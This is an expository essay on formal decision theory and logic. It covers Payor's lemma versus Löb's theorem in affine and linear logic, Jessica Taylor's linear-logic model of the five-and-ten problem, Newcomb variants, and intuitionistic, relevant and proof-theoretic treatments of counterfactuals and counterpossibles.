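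*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* applies the lemma to groups. Let E be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates. Each member cooperates if it can prove □E → E, where □E now means that every member can prove E. If all members follow this policy, then □(□E → E) → E, and the lemma gives E. The members can use different proof systems as long as each extends PA. By the post's count, this proof takes about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen for one that establishes Löb's theorem first.

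A commenter worried that a member would also cooperate if it could prove that E is unprovable, since □E → E would then be vacuously true. Payor replied that, by Löb's theorem, no member can prove this. We can't rely on that reply in a logic where Löb's theorem may fail, so it is worth checking whether affine logic leaves such a program open to exploitation.

Take a program A facing an opponent B, and let the letters also stand for "A cooperates" and "B cooperates". A's policy is A ↔ □(□A → B). The comments include a proof of A → □B, which means that A cooperates only if B provably does:

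1. A yields □A, because A is equivalent to a formula that begins with □ and D3 applies to it.
2. □A yields □□A, by D3.
3. A also yields □(□A → B), by the policy, and D2 turns this into □□A → □B.
4. Lines 2 and 3 give □B.

This proof uses A twice, so affine logic blocks it unless □-contraction holds. But we can reach almost the same conclusion by reasoning about the system from outside. If A cooperates, the system proves □A → B. By D1 it proves □(□A → B), which is equivalent to A, so it proves A, then □A, then B. This argument reuses only theorems. So A is safe if its proof system is sound, although A may be unable to prove this about itself.

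### Does the five-and-ten agent meet Payor's premise?

Since affine logic keeps Payor's lemma, we have to check that the lemma doesn't reintroduce the five-and-ten problem. When x is A = 5, the lemma's premise is □(□(A = 5) → A = 5) → A = 5. This means that if the system proves that a proof of A = 5 implies that the agent takes $5, then the agent takes $5.

The agent's program takes the $5 when it finds a proof of A = 10 → U = 0, not when it finds a proof of □(A = 5) → A = 5. The second proof would lead to the first if it guaranteed a proof of A = 5, but that guarantee is the formalised version of Löb's theorem. In PA the agent meets the premise only because of Löb's theorem. Without the theorem, we have no reason to think that it does.

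In S, the sentence H meets the premise of Löb's theorem but not Payor's premise. It meets Löb's because S proves □H → H. If it also met Payor's, H would be provable, and it isn't.

*Comparing Payor and Loeb*, a post from November 2025, notes more generally that the premises of Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma are equivalent for ordinary provability, but that the equivalence depends on Löb's theorem. The post calls □x "belief", □x → x "reliability" and □(□x → x) "trust". Löb's theorem derives belief from trust, whereas Payor's lemma derives belief only if trust provably implies x. A designer has to build that condition into the agents deliberately, as in the group policy above, but the five-and-ten agent met Löb's premise by accident.

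The post is mainly about agents that reason with probabilities, for which its author considers Payor's lemma more promising. Löb's theorem makes trusting one's belief in x equivalent to believing x, which is wrong for probabilities. For example, Anna may be confident that her probability for rain is accurate while thinking rain is very unlikely. The author had not found a way to turn Payor's lemma into a general decision procedure.

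Affine logic does not protect an agent that meets Payor's premise for a bad action. If a programmer wrote "take $5 if you can prove that a proof of taking $5 would make you take it", the lemma would make the bad choice self-fulfilling. That instruction is much stranger than the five-and-ten agent's, which is only to compare utilities.

### Can an agent use a provability claim only once?

The main objection to this approach is that □P is a mathematical fact, which we can use in a proof any number of times, unlike a dollar, which we can spend only once. We dropped contraction because it gave wrong results about money, which is no reason to drop it for statements about what PA proves.

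In linear logic, the natural translation of "P is provable" is therefore !□P. This allows contraction for exactly the statements where Löb's proof needs it. We can check that the marked box still satisfies the derivability conditions:

- D1: If P is a theorem, so is □P. Linear logic lets us mark anything that we have proved without unmarked assumptions, so !□P is a theorem too.
- D2: From !□(P ⊸ Q) and !□P we can derive □Q. Both assumptions have the mark, so we can mark the conclusion.
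- D3: We need !□P to yield !□!□P. The original D3 gives □□P, and the system only has to recognise that whoever can prove □P can also prove !□P.

Löb's proof then works again with !□ in place of □. The ! also allows weakening, so the proof of Payor's lemma works again too.

D1 makes □P a theorem whenever P is one, and theorems can be reused freely. This still holds if a defender leaves the mark off and reads □P as "I can carry out one search that finds a proof of P", on the grounds that searches take time. An agent that reasons with D1 would have an unlimited supply of these searches, so □P wouldn't represent a limited resource.

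Even without the mark, the rules for identity may bring contraction back. Suppose an equation s = t lets us replace s with t anywhere in a formula. If we start with the theorem (s = s) ⊗ (s = s) and replace the right-hand s in each equation with t, we get (s = t) ⊗ (s = t), so one use of s = t has given us two copies of it. A weaker rule for identity might not prevent this, since affine arithmetic can also prove by induction on s and t that s = t implies (s = t) ⊗ (s = t).

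Provability claims are then reusable too. In an arithmetic with symbols for enough functions, □P has the form "there is a number n such that f(n) = 0", where f checks whether n encodes a proof of P. Given one such n, we can duplicate the equation f(n) = 0 and derive □P from each copy. This fits Beklemishev and Shamkanov's report that □-contraction holds in an affine version of PA. To protect the agent by dropping contraction, a designer would have to weaken the arithmetic itself until it no longer allowed the fact that n encodes a proof of P to be used more than once.

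### How contraction came back in a theory of truth

Philosophers who study truth have more experience with this danger. In 2011 Elia Zardini proposed a theory in which every sentence is equivalent to the claim that it is true. The theory avoids Curry's paradox by dropping contraction. Murzi and Rossi explain in *Non-contractability and Revenge* (2018) that the theory's propositional part is affine logic with ⊗ for "and" and the parallel "or", so it keeps excluded middle. If a sentence φ satisfies φ → φ ⊗ φ and the corresponding principle for "or", the theory again allows classical reasoning about φ. Dropping contraction was supposed to affect only the paradoxical sentences, and Zardini offered a proof that the theory is consistent.

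The theory also needs a word for "all". Zardini treated "all x are F" as an infinite ⊗, meaning the first thing is F, the second thing is F, and so on, with a separate assumption for each. *On Zardini's Rules for Multiplicative Quantification as the Source of Contra(di)ctions* (Petersen, 2022) showed that this treatment brings contraction back.

For any sentence B, let B∞ be "for all x, B and T(x)", where T(x) is a trivial truth about x, such as "if x is red, x is red". Under Zardini's rules, B∞ amounts to infinitely many copies of B. If we remove one copy and renumber the rest, we still have infinitely many, so B∞ yields B ⊗ B∞. If we separate the even-numbered copies from the odd-numbered ones, we have two infinite supplies, so B∞ yields B∞ ⊗ B∞. This is contraction for B∞, although the theory has no contraction rule.

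To get a contradiction, Petersen uses a sentence F that is equivalent to infinitely many copies of "F is not true":

1. F yields one copy of "F is not true" and still leaves F.
2. The remaining F yields "F is true", which contradicts that copy.
3. So F is refutable from a single use of F, and "F is not true" is a theorem.
4. We can prove a theorem as often as we like, including once for each x, so F is also a theorem.

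Since F is both provable and refutable, weakening lets the theory prove everything. The result assumes the theory can form F. Petersen takes this to be part of the self-reference Zardini intended, but in 2018 Da Ré and Rosenblatt had concluded from a similar result that Zardini's language cannot express some self-referential sentences. Andreas Fjellstad had already found a gap in the consistency proof.

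Murzi and Rossi describe a different problem, which arises if we try to state within the theory which sentences are safe to reuse. Let κ be "this sentence is not both true and reusable". They argue that κ cannot be reusable, because reusing it leads to a contradiction. But then κ is not both true and reusable, so κ is a theorem, and theorems are reusable. The argument depends on their rules for "reusable", and they admit that a critic could question some of them.

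Petersen warns that there are many ways of "smuggling in" contraction along with new vocabulary, and suggests that a logic really free of it should have a proof of cut elimination that doesn't rely on induction on the complexity of formulas. S passes this test, because Beklemishev and Shamkanov's proof uses only the size of the proofs. But S has no quantifiers or identity, and an agent that reasons about programs needs both. An example from set theory shows that one extra axiom can bring contraction back. As Beklemishev and Shamkanov recount, Vyacheslav Grishin showed that without contraction it is consistent to assume that every condition defines a set, an assumption that leads to Russell's paradox in classical logic. He also showed that adding the axiom that sets with the same members are identical makes contraction provable.

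## What happens when the agent's choice itself is written in linear logic?

Jessica Taylor, who works on decision theory, used linear logic in a less radical way than dropping contraction from an agent's arithmetic. She left out provability and described the choice between the two bills as a pair of linear implications. Taking a bill is like putting a dollar into a vending machine, because the agent can't undo it and can't then take the other bill.

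### Two bills and one Start

Taylor's first version has four atomic formulas. Start and End are the states before and after the choice, and $5 and $10 mean having that bill. The two actions are:

- TakeFive: Start ⊸ End ⊗ $5
- TakeTen: Start ⊸ End ⊗ $10

The actions are standing rules, so we give them the ! mark, but Start has no mark. The agent tries to prove Start ⊸ End ⊗ $X for the highest possible X. For $10 the proof is:

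1. Start, TakeTen ⊢ End ⊗ $10. This is the ⊸ rule, applied to Start ⊢ Start and End ⊗ $10 ⊢ End ⊗ $10.
2. Start, !TakeFive, !TakeTen ⊢ End ⊗ $10. This is dereliction for TakeTen and weakening for TakeFive.
3. !TakeFive, !TakeTen ⊢ Start ⊸ End ⊗ $10. This is the conditional rule.

The same steps with the other action give a plan for $5. No proof gives the agent both bills, because each action uses up Start and neither action produces another Start. The best plan is therefore to take the $10.

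Taylor calls this version "utterly trivial". The five-and-ten problem is hard only when the agent is part of the world it reasons about, and here the agent has no source code.

### Adding the agent's program

In the second version, the agent's action always agrees with the output of a program M. Ret(M, "Ten") means that M returns "Ten". Each action now also yields a token recording what the agent did:

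- TakeFive: Start ⊸ End ⊗ $5 ⊗ !ITookFive
- TakeTen: Start ⊸ End ⊗ $10 ⊗ !ITookTen
- MachineFive: !ITookFive ⊸ !Ret(M, "Five")
- MachineTen: !ITookTen ⊸ !Ret(M, "Ten")

Taylor calls the tokens classical propositions, which the agent can copy or delete. We can express this with the ! mark, which nLab's *!-modality* also calls the "storage modality" because it allows duplication. The plan for taking $10 now has an extra step:

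1. Start, TakeTen ⊢ End ⊗ $10 ⊗ !ITookTen
2. !ITookTen, MachineTen ⊢ !Ret(M, "Ten")
3. Start, TakeTen, MachineTen ⊢ End ⊗ $10 ⊗ !Ret(M, "Ten")

The other plan also ends in End ⊗ $5 ⊗ !Ret(M, "Five"). In both plans the agent learns what M returns only by acting, because only the action supplies the token. If M never halts, the agent never acts, gets no token and cannot derive any output for M. Taylor notes that the construction fails if M has to answer within a fixed number of steps, because the agent could then run M for that long, learn its own action in advance and do the opposite.

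The extra step adds nothing to the agent's payoff here, but it matters when a second computer runs the same program. In *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism*, Taylor considers a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma in which an agent runs on one computer while a second computer starts in the same state and follows the same rules. The agent gets 10 if the second computer cooperates, plus 1 if its own computer defects. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by varying what the agent's own computer does while holding the other computer's behavior fixed, so it recommends defecting for the extra 1.

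We can write this problem with tokens too. Twin is a resource that stands for the other computer's single move, and we add the rule Twin ⊗ Ret(M, "Cooperate") ⊸ $10. An agent that cooperates gets a token, derives Ret(M, "Cooperate") and collects $10. An agent that defects can derive only Ret(M, "Defect"), so it gets $1. Twin must not have the ! mark, because the fact about M is reusable and an unlimited supply of twins would let one act of cooperation earn $10 any number of times.

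### Is there a fact about the other bill?

Suppose the agent has taken the $10 and asks what would have happened if it had taken the $5. On Taylor's reading, this question has no answer in the logic, because stating what happens in both cases would require using Start twice. But the proof system leaves the choice of proof open, so someone who has Start as an assumption can construct either plan, and carrying out a plan means taking that bill.

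Taylor says the logic is about the territory and the proof system is about the map. Only one course of events actually happens, but an agent that doesn't yet know its action can consider several. Further reasoning won't necessarily remove this freedom, because the agent can't use the connection between its action and M until it acts. Working out M's output directly also gets harder the longer M runs.

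The contrast between logic and proof system is less sharp than this suggests. Linear logic can't prove Start ⊢ (End ⊗ $5) ⊗ (End ⊗ $10), but it can prove Start ⊢ (End ⊗ $5) & (End ⊗ $10), because & lets both halves use the same Start. A single formula can therefore express what each action would yield. The two implications also appear together among the assumptions. The logic rules out having both outcomes, and it also rules out returning to Start after the choice.

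Taylor took the model as support for a view she calls counterfactual nonrealism. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* explains the view with a robot that learns its source code is "A" and then does X. Later it simulates A, which outputs X. It remembers feeling that it could have done Y, but a world in which A outputs Y is logically incoherent. According to the nonrealist, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. The robot's conditionals were informative only while it was uncertain about its action. Afterwards, all conditionals about Y are vacuously true. One drawback is that an observer who already knows what the robot will do can't use its conditionals to judge whether it chose well.

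Because of that drawback, Taylor had preferred another view, on which the robot's source code depends on its policy. If the robot had done Y on seeing the code "A", its code would have been different, perhaps "B", and it would never have seen "A". A commenter objected that such worlds may differ from ours in ways that have nothing to do with the decision. For example, an agent might have faced the same choice many times and always got 10 by going left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having a program that goes right despite this experience. Worlds containing such a program might be strange ones where going right yields 100, and the agent might go right for that reason. After building the linear model, Taylor moved back towards nonrealism, though without much confidence.

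### An agent that learns its choice in advance

The model so far gives the agent no way to know M's output before it acts. Taylor also considers what happens if the agent somehow becomes assured that M returns "Five". A program returns only one thing, so Ret(M, "Five") and Ret(M, "Ten") together yield 0, the constant from which everything follows. The agent can now argue:

1. Start ⊢ End ⊗ $10 ⊗ !Ret(M, "Ten"), by TakeTen and MachineTen
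2. Ret(M, "Five"), Ret(M, "Ten") ⊢ 0
3. Start, Ret(M, "Five") ⊢ End ⊗ $10 ⊗ 0, from lines 1 and 2
4. Start, Ret(M, "Five") ⊢ End ⊗ $1,000,000, because anything follows from 0

The only action in this proof is TakeTen, so an agent that maximises the amount it can guarantee takes the $10, and M returns "Ten". Any assurance that M returns "Five" must therefore be false. The same use of 0 that was a defect in the blocks world protects the agent here.

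Taylor describes this solution as essentially the one in Benson-Tilsen's paper, and the two match. Benson-Tilsen has the agent first look for a proof of an infinite payoff, which amounts to the chicken rule. In Taylor's model, an assurance that the agent won't take an action has the same effect, since the agent can then prove any payoff for that action. In a note added to *Subjective implication decision theory in critical agentialism*, she had already acknowledged that spurious counterfactuals affect her earlier theory by default and that playing chicken avoids them.

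The missing contraction plays no part, because the proof uses Start only once and so remains valid if we add contraction. Changing the agent's rule while keeping the logic, however, can change what the agent does. Line 4 also holds with $0 in place of $1,000,000, so an agent that values each action at the lowest amount it can prove will value the ten at $0, take the five and make the assurance true. Taylor mentions this danger herself and relies on the agent's maximising to avoid it.

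The model also doesn't test whether linear logic blocks Löb's theorem, because it has no □ with which to state the theorem. The assurance about M therefore has to come from outside the model. An agent that got this assurance by reasoning about its own proofs would need a theory of arithmetic, where the question of reusing provability claims would arise again.

Playing chicken can also lead to a bad choice if the assurance is false. An agent with a faulty proof checker might become convinced that M returns "Ten". By the same argument as before, taking the five seems to guarantee $1,000,000, so the agent takes the five. In the comments on *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Taylor concedes that the Troll Bridge problem is an obstacle for approaches that play chicken, and that nonrealism probably needs such an approach.

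### Newcomb's problem with single-use outputs

A commenter on the linear model had expected a more radical rule, under which an agent could use the fact of its action only once. Others had suggested that this might break the self-referential chains of reasoning behind spurious counterfactuals. The commenter pointed out that the rule would cause trouble in Newcomb's problem, where the agent's output has to be used in both the predictor's reasoning and the choice of boxes.

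In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, these two uses are the two calls to the agent's program. To write this in linear logic, let One mean that the agent's program returns "take one box" and Both that it returns "take both". Fill and Open are single-use resources for the two calls:

- Fill ⊗ One ⊸ Full
- Fill ⊗ Both ⊸ Empty
- Open ⊗ One ⊗ Full ⊸ $1,000,000
- Open ⊗ One ⊗ Empty ⊸ $0
- Open ⊗ Both ⊗ Full ⊸ $1,001,000
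- Open ⊗ Both ⊗ Empty ⊸ $1,000

What the agent can prove depends on how we describe its choice:

| The agent's choice | Payoffs it can prove |
|---|---|
| One & Both | none |
| (One & Both) ⊗ (One & Both) | $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 |
| !One & !Both | $1,000 and $1,000,000 |

In the first row, filling the box uses up the output and leaves nothing for opening it, which is the commenter's objection. Supplying a second output, as in the second row, makes things worse. The agent can choose One for the predictor and Both for itself, and "prove" that it gets $1,001,000, which no agent can get when both calls run the same program. In the last row, the agent chooses once and can then use the result as often as necessary. It gets the correct two payoffs and takes one box. The ! has to be on each output separately, because with !(One & Both) the agent could choose afresh for each call,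 as in the second row.

As the commenter acknowledged, the objection does not apply to Taylor's model, because her tokens are reusable. Only Start is single-use, which is correct because the agent acts once, no matter how many predictors have run its program.

The objection counts against the radical proposal. A program can search for a proof of P and return "found" if it finds one. The statement that this program returns "found" is □P. If the agent can reuse facts about what any program returns, it can reuse □P. Reusing □P is the only contraction that Löb's proof needs. To block Löb's theorem this way, a designer would have to make only some program outputs reusable and give a reason for the difference.

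### What linear logic adds to the model

The same commenter asked what linear logic let Taylor do that she could not do some other way, since she used it only to specify a model of the world and her remedy for spurious counterfactuals was already known. Taylor answered by comparing the model with modal updateless decision theory and claimed several advantages for her approach.

In the five-and-ten problem, Taylor's agent doesn't need an infinite search for proofs, because the two payoffs are axioms and it can compare them at once. But this saving comes from how the problem is described. The modal agent has to derive the payoffs from the universe's source code, and if the universe performed a long calculation before paying out, Taylor's agent would have to follow that calculation too.

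She also claimed that the model handles multi-step decisions more elegantly. Suppose a collector at the exit pays $20 for the $5 bill. We replace End in the first version with Exit and add two actions, Exit ⊗ $5 ⊸ End ⊗ $20 and Exit ⊸ End. Linear logic then gives three plans, worth $5, $10 and $20, and the best one begins by taking the smaller bill. The proofs chain the actions together, so nobody has to list the combinations in advance.

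Problems are harder when the outcome in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor flips a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10. On tails it pays the agent $1,000,000 if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. If the coin is written as Heads ⊕ Tails, the agent has a token for paying only in the heads branch, where paying earns nothing. The agent isn't asked to pay in the tails branch, so it has no token there from which to derive the $1,000,000. The best plan is therefore to refuse. Under Taylor's earlier theory, the agent also refuses once it has seen heads, although it would have chosen to pay if it had decided before the flip and weighted both results equally. Taylor regards this as an inconsistency. Deciding before the flip doesn't help an agent that only maximises guaranteed money, since a promise to pay guarantees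 nothing better than losing $10. Such an agent needs probabilities, which ⊕ doesn't express.

Another advantage Taylor lists is that the model works for agents that don't know their source code, since the first version doesn't mention source code. She acknowledges, however, that such an agent loses the connection with its twin.

She also finds it philosophically unclear why an agent should search for material implications, the classical "if … then" that is true whenever its antecedent is false. Her own formulas describe what an action uses up and what it yields, so each step has an obvious meaning. Linear logic does contribute this clear description of a choice, but the agent still needs the chicken rule or something like it.

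### Leong's objection to the logical "if"

Chris Leong, in *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, blames spurious counterfactuals on an attempt to let theorem provers make decisions by using the logical "if" as the counterfactual "if". Leong thinks almost any system built differently would avoid the problem. If so, avoiding it is weak evidence that a system represents counterfactuals well, and a philosophical argument for the system would be more persuasive.

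Taylor replied that she had discussed spurious counterfactuals in an appendix because she expected readers to ask about them, and that the model was never meant to solve them. It was meant to give a precise framework in which an agent has choices and also believes that its choices match the output of a particular program, which gives it some properties of free will and some of determinism. Leong was wary of this description too, because an agent may model its situation as though it had free will without believing that it does, just as someone who rounds numbers to simplify a calculation doesn't believe that the values are whole numbers.

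Taylor also argued that the five-and-ten problem isn't limited to proof-based agents. Evidential decision theory conditions on each action, so it can't evaluate taking the $10 if the agent is certain to take the $5. A causal decision theory agent gets the right answer by imagining an event that the laws of physics rule out. Taylor then adds a demon that destroys the universe if it detects a violation of physics. The demon should make no difference, since no violation ever occurs, but the causal agent now expects every action it won't take to destroy the universe. Leong conceded that the problem was broader than expected, but still held that it is hard only for systems with a particular weakness.

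Taylor's own model is evidence that the weakness is common. It uses ⊸ for "if" instead of the classical conditional, yet the assurance that M returns "Five" makes Start ⊸ End ⊗ $1,000,000 provable for no good reason. Leong is right, though, that escaping the five-and-ten problem doesn't show that an agent evaluates its options well.

A variant of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes illustrates this. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, a perfect predictor puts the million in the box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it there, will take just that box. An agent that sees the million therefore knows that it will take one box. If Taylor's agent treats this as an assurance about M, taking both boxes yields 0, from which any payoff follows, so it would take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. Leong proposes evaluating the options from an imagined state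 of knowledge in which some of what the agent knows is erased. Once the sight of the million is erased, the agent no longer knows what it will do, and it can compare a policy of taking one box with a policy of taking both.

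## What can these logics say about what would have happened?

On Taylor's nonrealist view, there is no fact about what the agent would have got from the bill it left behind. People still often make such claims, and logicians have developed special conditionals for them. A counterfactual, written A > B, means "if A had been the case, B would have been the case". Replacing the classical "if" with ⊸ or with a relevant conditional doesn't produce a counterfactual, because two patterns of inference that are valid for most implications fail for counterfactuals.

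### Strengthening and chaining

Strengthening is the inference from "if A, then B" to "if A and C, then B". Suppose Anna would have got a candy bar if she had put a dollar in the machine. It doesn't follow that she would have got one if she had put the dollar in during a power cut.

Chaining is the inference from "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" to "if A, then C". *Filling in the semantics for intuitionistic conditional logic* (Dufty and de Groot, 2025) gives the example of someone who would quit her job if she won the lottery, and who couldn't buy a house if she quit her job. Chaining yields the dubious conclusion that she couldn't buy a house if she won the lottery.

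Linear implication allows chaining. Let W be "she wins", Q "she quits" and N "she can't buy a house". Given W, W ⊸ Q yields Q, and Q ⊸ N then yields N, so W ⊸ N follows from the two implications. The proof uses each assumption exactly once, so it needs neither weakening nor contraction. Planning depends on chaining because a plan uses the result of one action in the next.

Whether ⊸ allows strengthening depends on which "and" we use. Let D be Anna's dollar, C the candy bar and P the power cut. D ⊸ C doesn't entail D ⊗ P ⊸ C, because P would be left over. But it entails D ⊗ P ⊸ C ⊗ P, so Anna gets her candy bar and the power is still off. The same inference carried on(b, c) through the plan for three blocks. Linear logic avoids frame axioms by assuming that facts missing from an action's formula don't interfere with the action, which is a form of strengthening. To model the power cut correctly,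 we would have to list electricity among the machine's preconditions.

The relevant logic R allows both patterns. Chaining is a basic principle of R, so the same conclusion about the lottery follows. For strengthening, suppose that if Bert presses the switch, the light comes on. In R, "Bert presses the switch and the bulb is broken" entails "Bert presses the switch", so chaining gives "if Bert presses the switch and the bulb is broken, the light comes on". Only the version with two separate suppositions, "if Bert presses the switch, then if the bulb is broken, the light comes on", does not follow in R, because its proof would never use the supposition that the bulb is broken.

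### The nearest worlds

The standard semantics comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. A > B is true if B is true in the worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. In *On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference*, Więckowski (2025) uses an example of Stalnaker's to explain why chaining fails under this semantics. If J. Edgar Hoover had been born in Russia, he would have been a Communist, and if he had been a Communist, he would have been a traitor. But he wouldn't have been a traitor if he had been born in Russia. The two premises concern different worlds, because in the most similar worlds where Hoover is a Communist he is still an American, and the worlds where he is born in Russia are less similar to ours.

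Weaker versions of both patterns survive in many conditional logics. Dufty and de Groot call them "cautious":

- Cautious transitivity: from A > B and (A ∧ B) > C, infer A > C.
- Cautious monotonicity: from A > B and A > C, infer (A ∧ B) > C.

In the lottery example, cautious transitivity would require the false premise that she couldn't buy a house if she won the lottery and quit her job. Cautious monotonicity lets us add B to the antecedent only if B would have been true anyway. Anna's dollar wouldn't have caused a power cut, so we can't add one to the antecedent.

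### Counterfactuals with an intuitionistic base

Most of this work adds > to classical logic. Yale Weiss added it to intuitionistic logic in 2019, and Ciardelli and Liu (2019), in *Intuitionistic Conditional Logics*, extended his approach to counterparts of Lewis's and Stalnaker's best-known systems. Their worlds are partial states of an inquiry. Each state establishes some statements and leaves others open, and a refinement of a state establishes everything the state does and possibly more. The logic has two conditionals:

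- A → B holds in a state if B holds in every refinement of that state where A holds.
- A > B holds in a state if B holds throughout a "hypothetical context", the set of states that might have obtained if A had been the case. These need not be refinements of the actual state.

Ciardelli and Liu illustrate the difference with a murder. When we say "If the butler didn't do it, the gardener did", we suppose that we learn something about the actual crime. When we say "If the butler had not done it, the gardener would have", we suppose that events had gone differently. Someone can accept the first statement and reject the second. An agent weighing its options seems to need the second kind of statement, but the five-and-ten agent searches only for proofs of ordinary implications.

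An intuitionistic base separates two principles that are equivalent in classical logic. Stalnaker assumed that for each possible antecedent there is a single nearest world, which classically gives both of these:

- Conditional excluded middle: (A > B) ∨ (A > ¬B)
- Determinacy: if A > (B ∨ C), then A > B or A > C

Suppose Bert didn't toss his coin. The nearest state in which he tossed it may leave the result open, with one refinement in which the coin lands heads and another in which it lands tails. "It would have landed heads" then fails, because the state doesn't establish heads. "It would not have landed heads" also fails, because one of the state's refinements establishes heads. So conditional excluded middle is invalid, even though we considered only one nearest state and its refinements. Determinacy remains valid, because a state establishes "B or C" only by establishing B or establishing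 C.

Weiss showed that conditional excluded middle makes the entire logic classical if A and A > B together imply B. If A is a tautology, conditional excluded middle gives A > B or A > ¬B, and since A is true, B or ¬B follows for any B. Weiss concluded that Stalnaker's logic has no intuitionistic counterpart. Ciardelli and Liu later constructed one by replacing conditional excluded middle with determinacy, which suggests that conditional excluded middle depends as much on classical logic as on Stalnaker's idea about counterfactuals.

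Ciardelli and Liu also mention some experimental evidence for a base weaker than classical logic. Suppose a light is on when its two switches are both up or both down, and both are now up. Consider "if one switch or the other were not up, the light would be off" and "if the switches were not both up, the light would be off". Classical conditional logics treat these as equivalent, because "not A or not B" is classically equivalent to "not both A and B". In experiments that Ciardelli and two colleagues published in 2018, people did not in general judge such pairs alike. Intuitionistic logic permits this difference because it doesn't treat the two antecedents as equivalent. Ciardelli and Liu leave open whether intuitionistic logic also explains the difference.

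### Marking assumptions as factual or counterfactual

Ciardelli and Liu also ask what it would take to prove a counterfactual constructively. Więckowski's answer uses no worlds at all. His starting point is an ordinary intuitionistic proof system, which determines what counts as an established fact. A second system, built on top of the first, lets us make an assumption in one of three modes:

- factual, if the first system has established the statement
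- counterfactual, if it has not
- independent, whether or not it has

A conclusion that depends on a counterfactual assumption has counterfactual status. To prove A > B, we assume A in the counterfactual mode, derive B and discharge the assumption. To use A > B, we need A with counterfactual status.

For example, suppose Anna kept her dollar, and that if she had put it in the machine (D), she would have got a candy bar (C) or a gumball (G). We can derive that if she had put it in, then if she had not got a candy bar, she would have got a gumball:

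| Line | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D > (C ∨ G) | independent assumption |
| 2 | D | counterfactual assumption |
| 3 | C ∨ G | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | ¬C | counterfactual assumption |
| 5 | G | line 3 by cases: C contradicts line 4, so G follows by explosion; in the other case we have G already |
| 6 | ¬C > G | line 5, discharging line 4 |
| 7 | D > (¬C > G) | line 6, discharging line 2 |

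If the first system had established that Anna put her dollar in, line 2 would not be allowed. We could then assume D only in the factual or independent mode, and neither lets us apply line 1. We can instead use a factual assumption to prove a different kind of conditional, "since A is the case, B is the case".

Further restrictions block the two problematic patterns. A statement derived from one counterfactual can't be used as the antecedent of another, so we can infer that Hoover would have been a Communist if he had been born in Russia, but we can't go further. To block strengthening, Więckowski forbids discharging a counterfactual assumption "A and C" if the proof used only A. This is stricter than R, which allows proofs that use only one half of a conjunction.

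The restrictions also rule out some harmless inferences. "If Anna had put in two dollars, she would have got a candy bar and a gumball" should imply that she would have got a candy bar, but Więckowski's list of principles shows that this inference fails in his system, as does cautious transitivity. Both are valid on the nearest-worlds account. His system clearly explains what a proof of a counterfactual is, but it excludes a good deal of ordinary counterfactual reasoning.

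### Why an agent with fixed source code needs counterpossibles

Some counterfactuals suppose something that could have happened, such as Hoover being born in Russia, but a deterministic program couldn't have returned a different output from the same input. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) conclude that a deterministic agent needs counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals with logically impossible antecedents.

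Causal decision theory supposes only that the agent's hardware does something different. This is a physical event like any other, so supposing it doesn't contradict arithmetic, but the theory recommends defecting in the twin prisoner's dilemma. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each of the two copies gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. To take into account that the copies can't act differently, the agent has to suppose that its program returns something else, which contradicts arithmetic for all but one of its options. The problem doesn't require perfect copies. An agent could face a similar dilemma with its own programmers if they could predict its choice with 90% accuracy.

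Some counterpossibles seem sensible. Soares and Fallenstein mention "if P = NP, the encryption used on the internet would fail", where P = NP is the claim that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. This conditional seems informative, and a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't make it less informative.

The standard semantics can't distinguish sensible counterpossibles from absurd ones because it makes them all true. It counts "if A were true, B would be true" as true when B is true in all the nearest possible worlds where A is true, which holds automatically if there are no such worlds. Every possible world obeys logic and arithmetic, so a program that returns "Five" in our world returns "Five" in all of them, and there is no world where it returns "Ten". "If the agent had taken the $10, it would have got nothing" is therefore vacuously true, like a spurious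 counterfactual, although it is no longer an ordinary implication.

Vacuism is the view that all counterpossibles are true. In *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, Huang and Wen (2026) object to it using the example of Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is impossible with ruler and compass. They accept that we would have been surprised if he had succeeded, but deny that his success would have cured sick children in Afghanistan. Timothy Williamson defends vacuism because it gives a stronger logic. That strength doesn't help an agent compare impossible options, because vacuism implies that every option would lead to every payoff.

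The logics considered so far differ on this point:

| Logic | Does an impossible antecedent yield every consequent? |
|---|---|
| Linear logic (⊸) | only if we express "A is impossible" as "A yields 0" |
| Relevant logic (R) | no |
| Stalnaker's and Lewis's logics | yes |
| Weiss's basic intuitionistic logic | no |
| Ciardelli and Liu's counterparts of Lewis's and Stalnaker's logics | yes |
| Więckowski's system | yes, unless we remove explosion |

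Weiss's basic logic avoids vacuism only because it doesn't guarantee that A > A. If we add this principle, as Ciardelli and Liu's stronger systems do, then a contradiction counterfactually implies itself. The basic logic lets us replace a consequent with anything it entails, and a contradiction entails every B, so the contradiction counterfactually implies every B.

In Więckowski's system the problem extends to antecedents that are possible but false. If we assume ¬A in the independent mode and A in the counterfactual mode, we get a contradiction. Explosion then gives any B, and discharging A gives A > B. The proof uses both assumptions, and none of the restrictions applies to it. So once we grant that Hoover was not born in Russia, we can prove any claim about what would have been true if he had been. Więckowski mentions a minimal version of the system without explosion, which blocks this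 proof. But it also blocks the derivation about the candy bar and the gumball, which needs explosion in line 5.

### Impossible worlds and who chooses them

The obvious remedy is to add worlds where impossible things are true. Daniel Nolan proposed this, with the condition that every possible world is more similar to ours than any impossible world. Ordinary counterfactuals then still concern only possible worlds, so classical reasoning about them remains valid.

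Relevant logic already has such worlds, because its semantics includes some where A and ¬A are both true and B is not. According to *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017), Mares and Fuhrmann developed relevance logics that can handle counterfactuals, also using possible-worlds semantics. These worlds improve on the standard semantics because a contradiction can be true in one of them without making everything true. They are also constrained, because if A → B holds in the actual world of a relevant model, B is true in every world where A is true, including the impossible ones.

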